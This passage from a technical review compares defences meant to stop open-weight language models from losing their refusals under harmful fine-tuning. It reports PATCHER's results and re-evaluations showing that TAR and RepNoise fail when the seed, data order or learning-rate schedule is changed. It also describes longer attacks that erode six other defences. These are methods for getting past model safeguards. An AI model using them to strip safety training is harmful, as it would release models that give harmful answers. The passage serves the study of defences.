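T_train and T_test are the lengths of the simulated and the real attack. M₋ and M₊ bound how quickly the gradients of the harmful and the safe loss can change, and G bounds the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. The second term disappears when the simulated attack is as long as the real one, which is the reason to use longer simulations. The first term remains because it comes from ignoring second derivatives. Using the same attack vector for k updates adds an error proportional to η²k, which is small when the learning rate η is small. The proof motivates the method but guarantees little, because it assumes a small learning rate, a region where the loss is smooth, and an attacker with the same data as the developer.

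In the main tests, the attacker fine-tuned all 1.5 billion weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. The table shows how often the model then gave harmful answers to harmful prompts from three collections, as a percentage averaged over five runs. The Vaccine defence trains refusals while disturbing the model's internal signals, and the Booster defence penalises the progress of a simulated one-step attack.

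| Defence | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 48.5% | 71.7% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 43.4% | 63.9% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

PATCHER cut the rate by more than half on all three collections. None of the other specialised defences beat ordinary safety fine-tuning. TAR's poor result is little evidence of how well it achieves its main purpose, which was to block weapons knowledge rather than preserve refusals.

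PATCHER's protection depended on where the attacker's examples came from. The examples in the table came from BeaverTails, the dataset PATCHER had trained against. With harmful examples from another dataset, Toxic-DPO, the AdvBench rate was 71.4 per cent, compared with 76.1 per cent for ordinary safety fine-tuning. PATCHER also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

As with MLAC and TAR, the length of the simulated attack mattered. Simulations of 50 steps gave little protection, and results improved quickly up to 300 steps before levelling off. Reusing each attack vector for 500 updates instead of 1,000 would have strengthened the defence, lowering the AdvBench rate from 18.2 to 11.0 per cent. Training PATCHER took 2.25 hours, compared with 2.5 hours for TAR and one hour for ordinary safety fine-tuning. A version that runs the two stages in parallel took 1.55 hours but needed about twice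 the memory. The time savings over TAR are modest, but PATCHER simulated far longer attacks in that time.

### Repeating the attacks on TAR

A defence can look strong because an attack happened to fail. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024) shows this for TAR and for RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal representation of harmful text towards random noise. Henderson, who had led the Stanford work with Mitchell, co-wrote the paper.

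Later tests repeated three fine-tuning attacks from TAR's original evaluation five times each on its biosecurity model, changing only the random seed. Two of the attacks had originally failed, and the third had raised accuracy on hazardous questions to about 45 per cent. In the new runs, all three exceeded 60 per cent at least once, close to the undefended model's score. RepNoise's original tests always presented the attacker's examples in the same order. When the examples were shuffled, some runs at the two higher learning rates made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

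An attacker can make five attempts and keep the best, so the worst result for the developer matters more than the average. The original evaluation of TAR averaged the results of 28 attacks. The two attacks that used adapters both succeeded, but they made up only a fourteenth of the average.

The researchers also looked at why TAR had stopped some attacks. In the first few steps, the gradients became enormous and the loss jumped, probably because the oversized updates damaged the model. A learning-rate schedule with a gentler start removed the jump, and fine-tuning then reliably recovered most of the hazardous knowledge. TAR seems to have relied on gradients that were too large, whereas the earlier flat-ground example relied on gradients that were too small, but in both cases the attacker could get around the problem by changing the step size.

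The models had also never lost the knowledge. Fine-tuning RepNoise on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning TAR on text it was supposed to retain made much of its hazardous knowledge accessible again, though this result is harder to interpret because the original version of that text was contaminated with biology.

While the evaluation was under way, Tamirisa and colleagues released a corrected biosecurity model, trained after they had removed the contamination. The evaluators describe the release as independent of their findings. The first model had scored near chance on hazardous questions in the standard format but above 45 per cent on the same questions in its usual chat format. The corrected model did not have this weakness.

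The correction made the model worse at ordinary tasks. It often answered harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with garbled text. The evaluators measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to another language model. Perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the corrected one. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 74.4 per cent without TAR to 4.8 per cent with the corrected version. The corrected model's general accuracy on MMLU was 55.0 per cent, which showed little sign of such severe damage.

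The claims for TAR have also narrowed. The evaluators quote the original paper as claiming resistance to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, while the revised paper claims resistance to hundreds.

### Training for longer

Those tests changed details of the attack, whereas Zloczower and colleagues kept the attack the same and ran it for longer. They argue that every defence in their survey is built around a limited picture of the attacker, such as small changes to the weights, the harmful representations present during training, a short simulated attack, or a trained link between harmful and harmless behaviour. Nothing maintains the protection after release, so enough fine-tuning should move the model beyond what the developer prepared for.

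SEAM illustrates this argument clearly because its training makes the two gradients oppose each other at the released weights. Both gradients change as the attacker's training changes the weights, and nothing in that training keeps them opposed.

The experiment tested six defences, including CTRAP, SDD, Vaccine and Booster, on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The attacker trained adapters on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps, at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs on defended models. A separate model scored the harmfulness of the models' answers from 0 to 1 at 21 points during training. Capability was measured with 600 questions from general tests.

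Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. The increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so harmfulness barely rose in some runs. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference after three passes. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

CTRAP's result on the model Zephyr-7B is the most informative about self-destruction, because the attacker lost some general ability but still had a usable harmful model. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. A defence called VAA, which trains refusals to survive small changes to the weights, kept Zephyr's harmfulness from ever exceeding 0.069. But the VAA-defended model's capability was only 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the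 undefended model.

The experiment supports the prediction that resistance erodes, but it doesn't establish the proposed cause, because Zloczower and colleagues measured harmfulness and capability, not whether the weights had left a protected region. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model. An attacker therefore wouldn't have needed unusually long training to overcome many of these defences. Each run also used a single random seed, which is a limitation given how much the seed mattered for TAR.

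SEAM, MLAC, TAR and PATCHER were not among the six. SEAM's main test attack lasted 250 steps, less than a tenth as long as these attacks. So although SEAM models collapse under short, intense attacks, their protection could still erode under longer, gentler ones.
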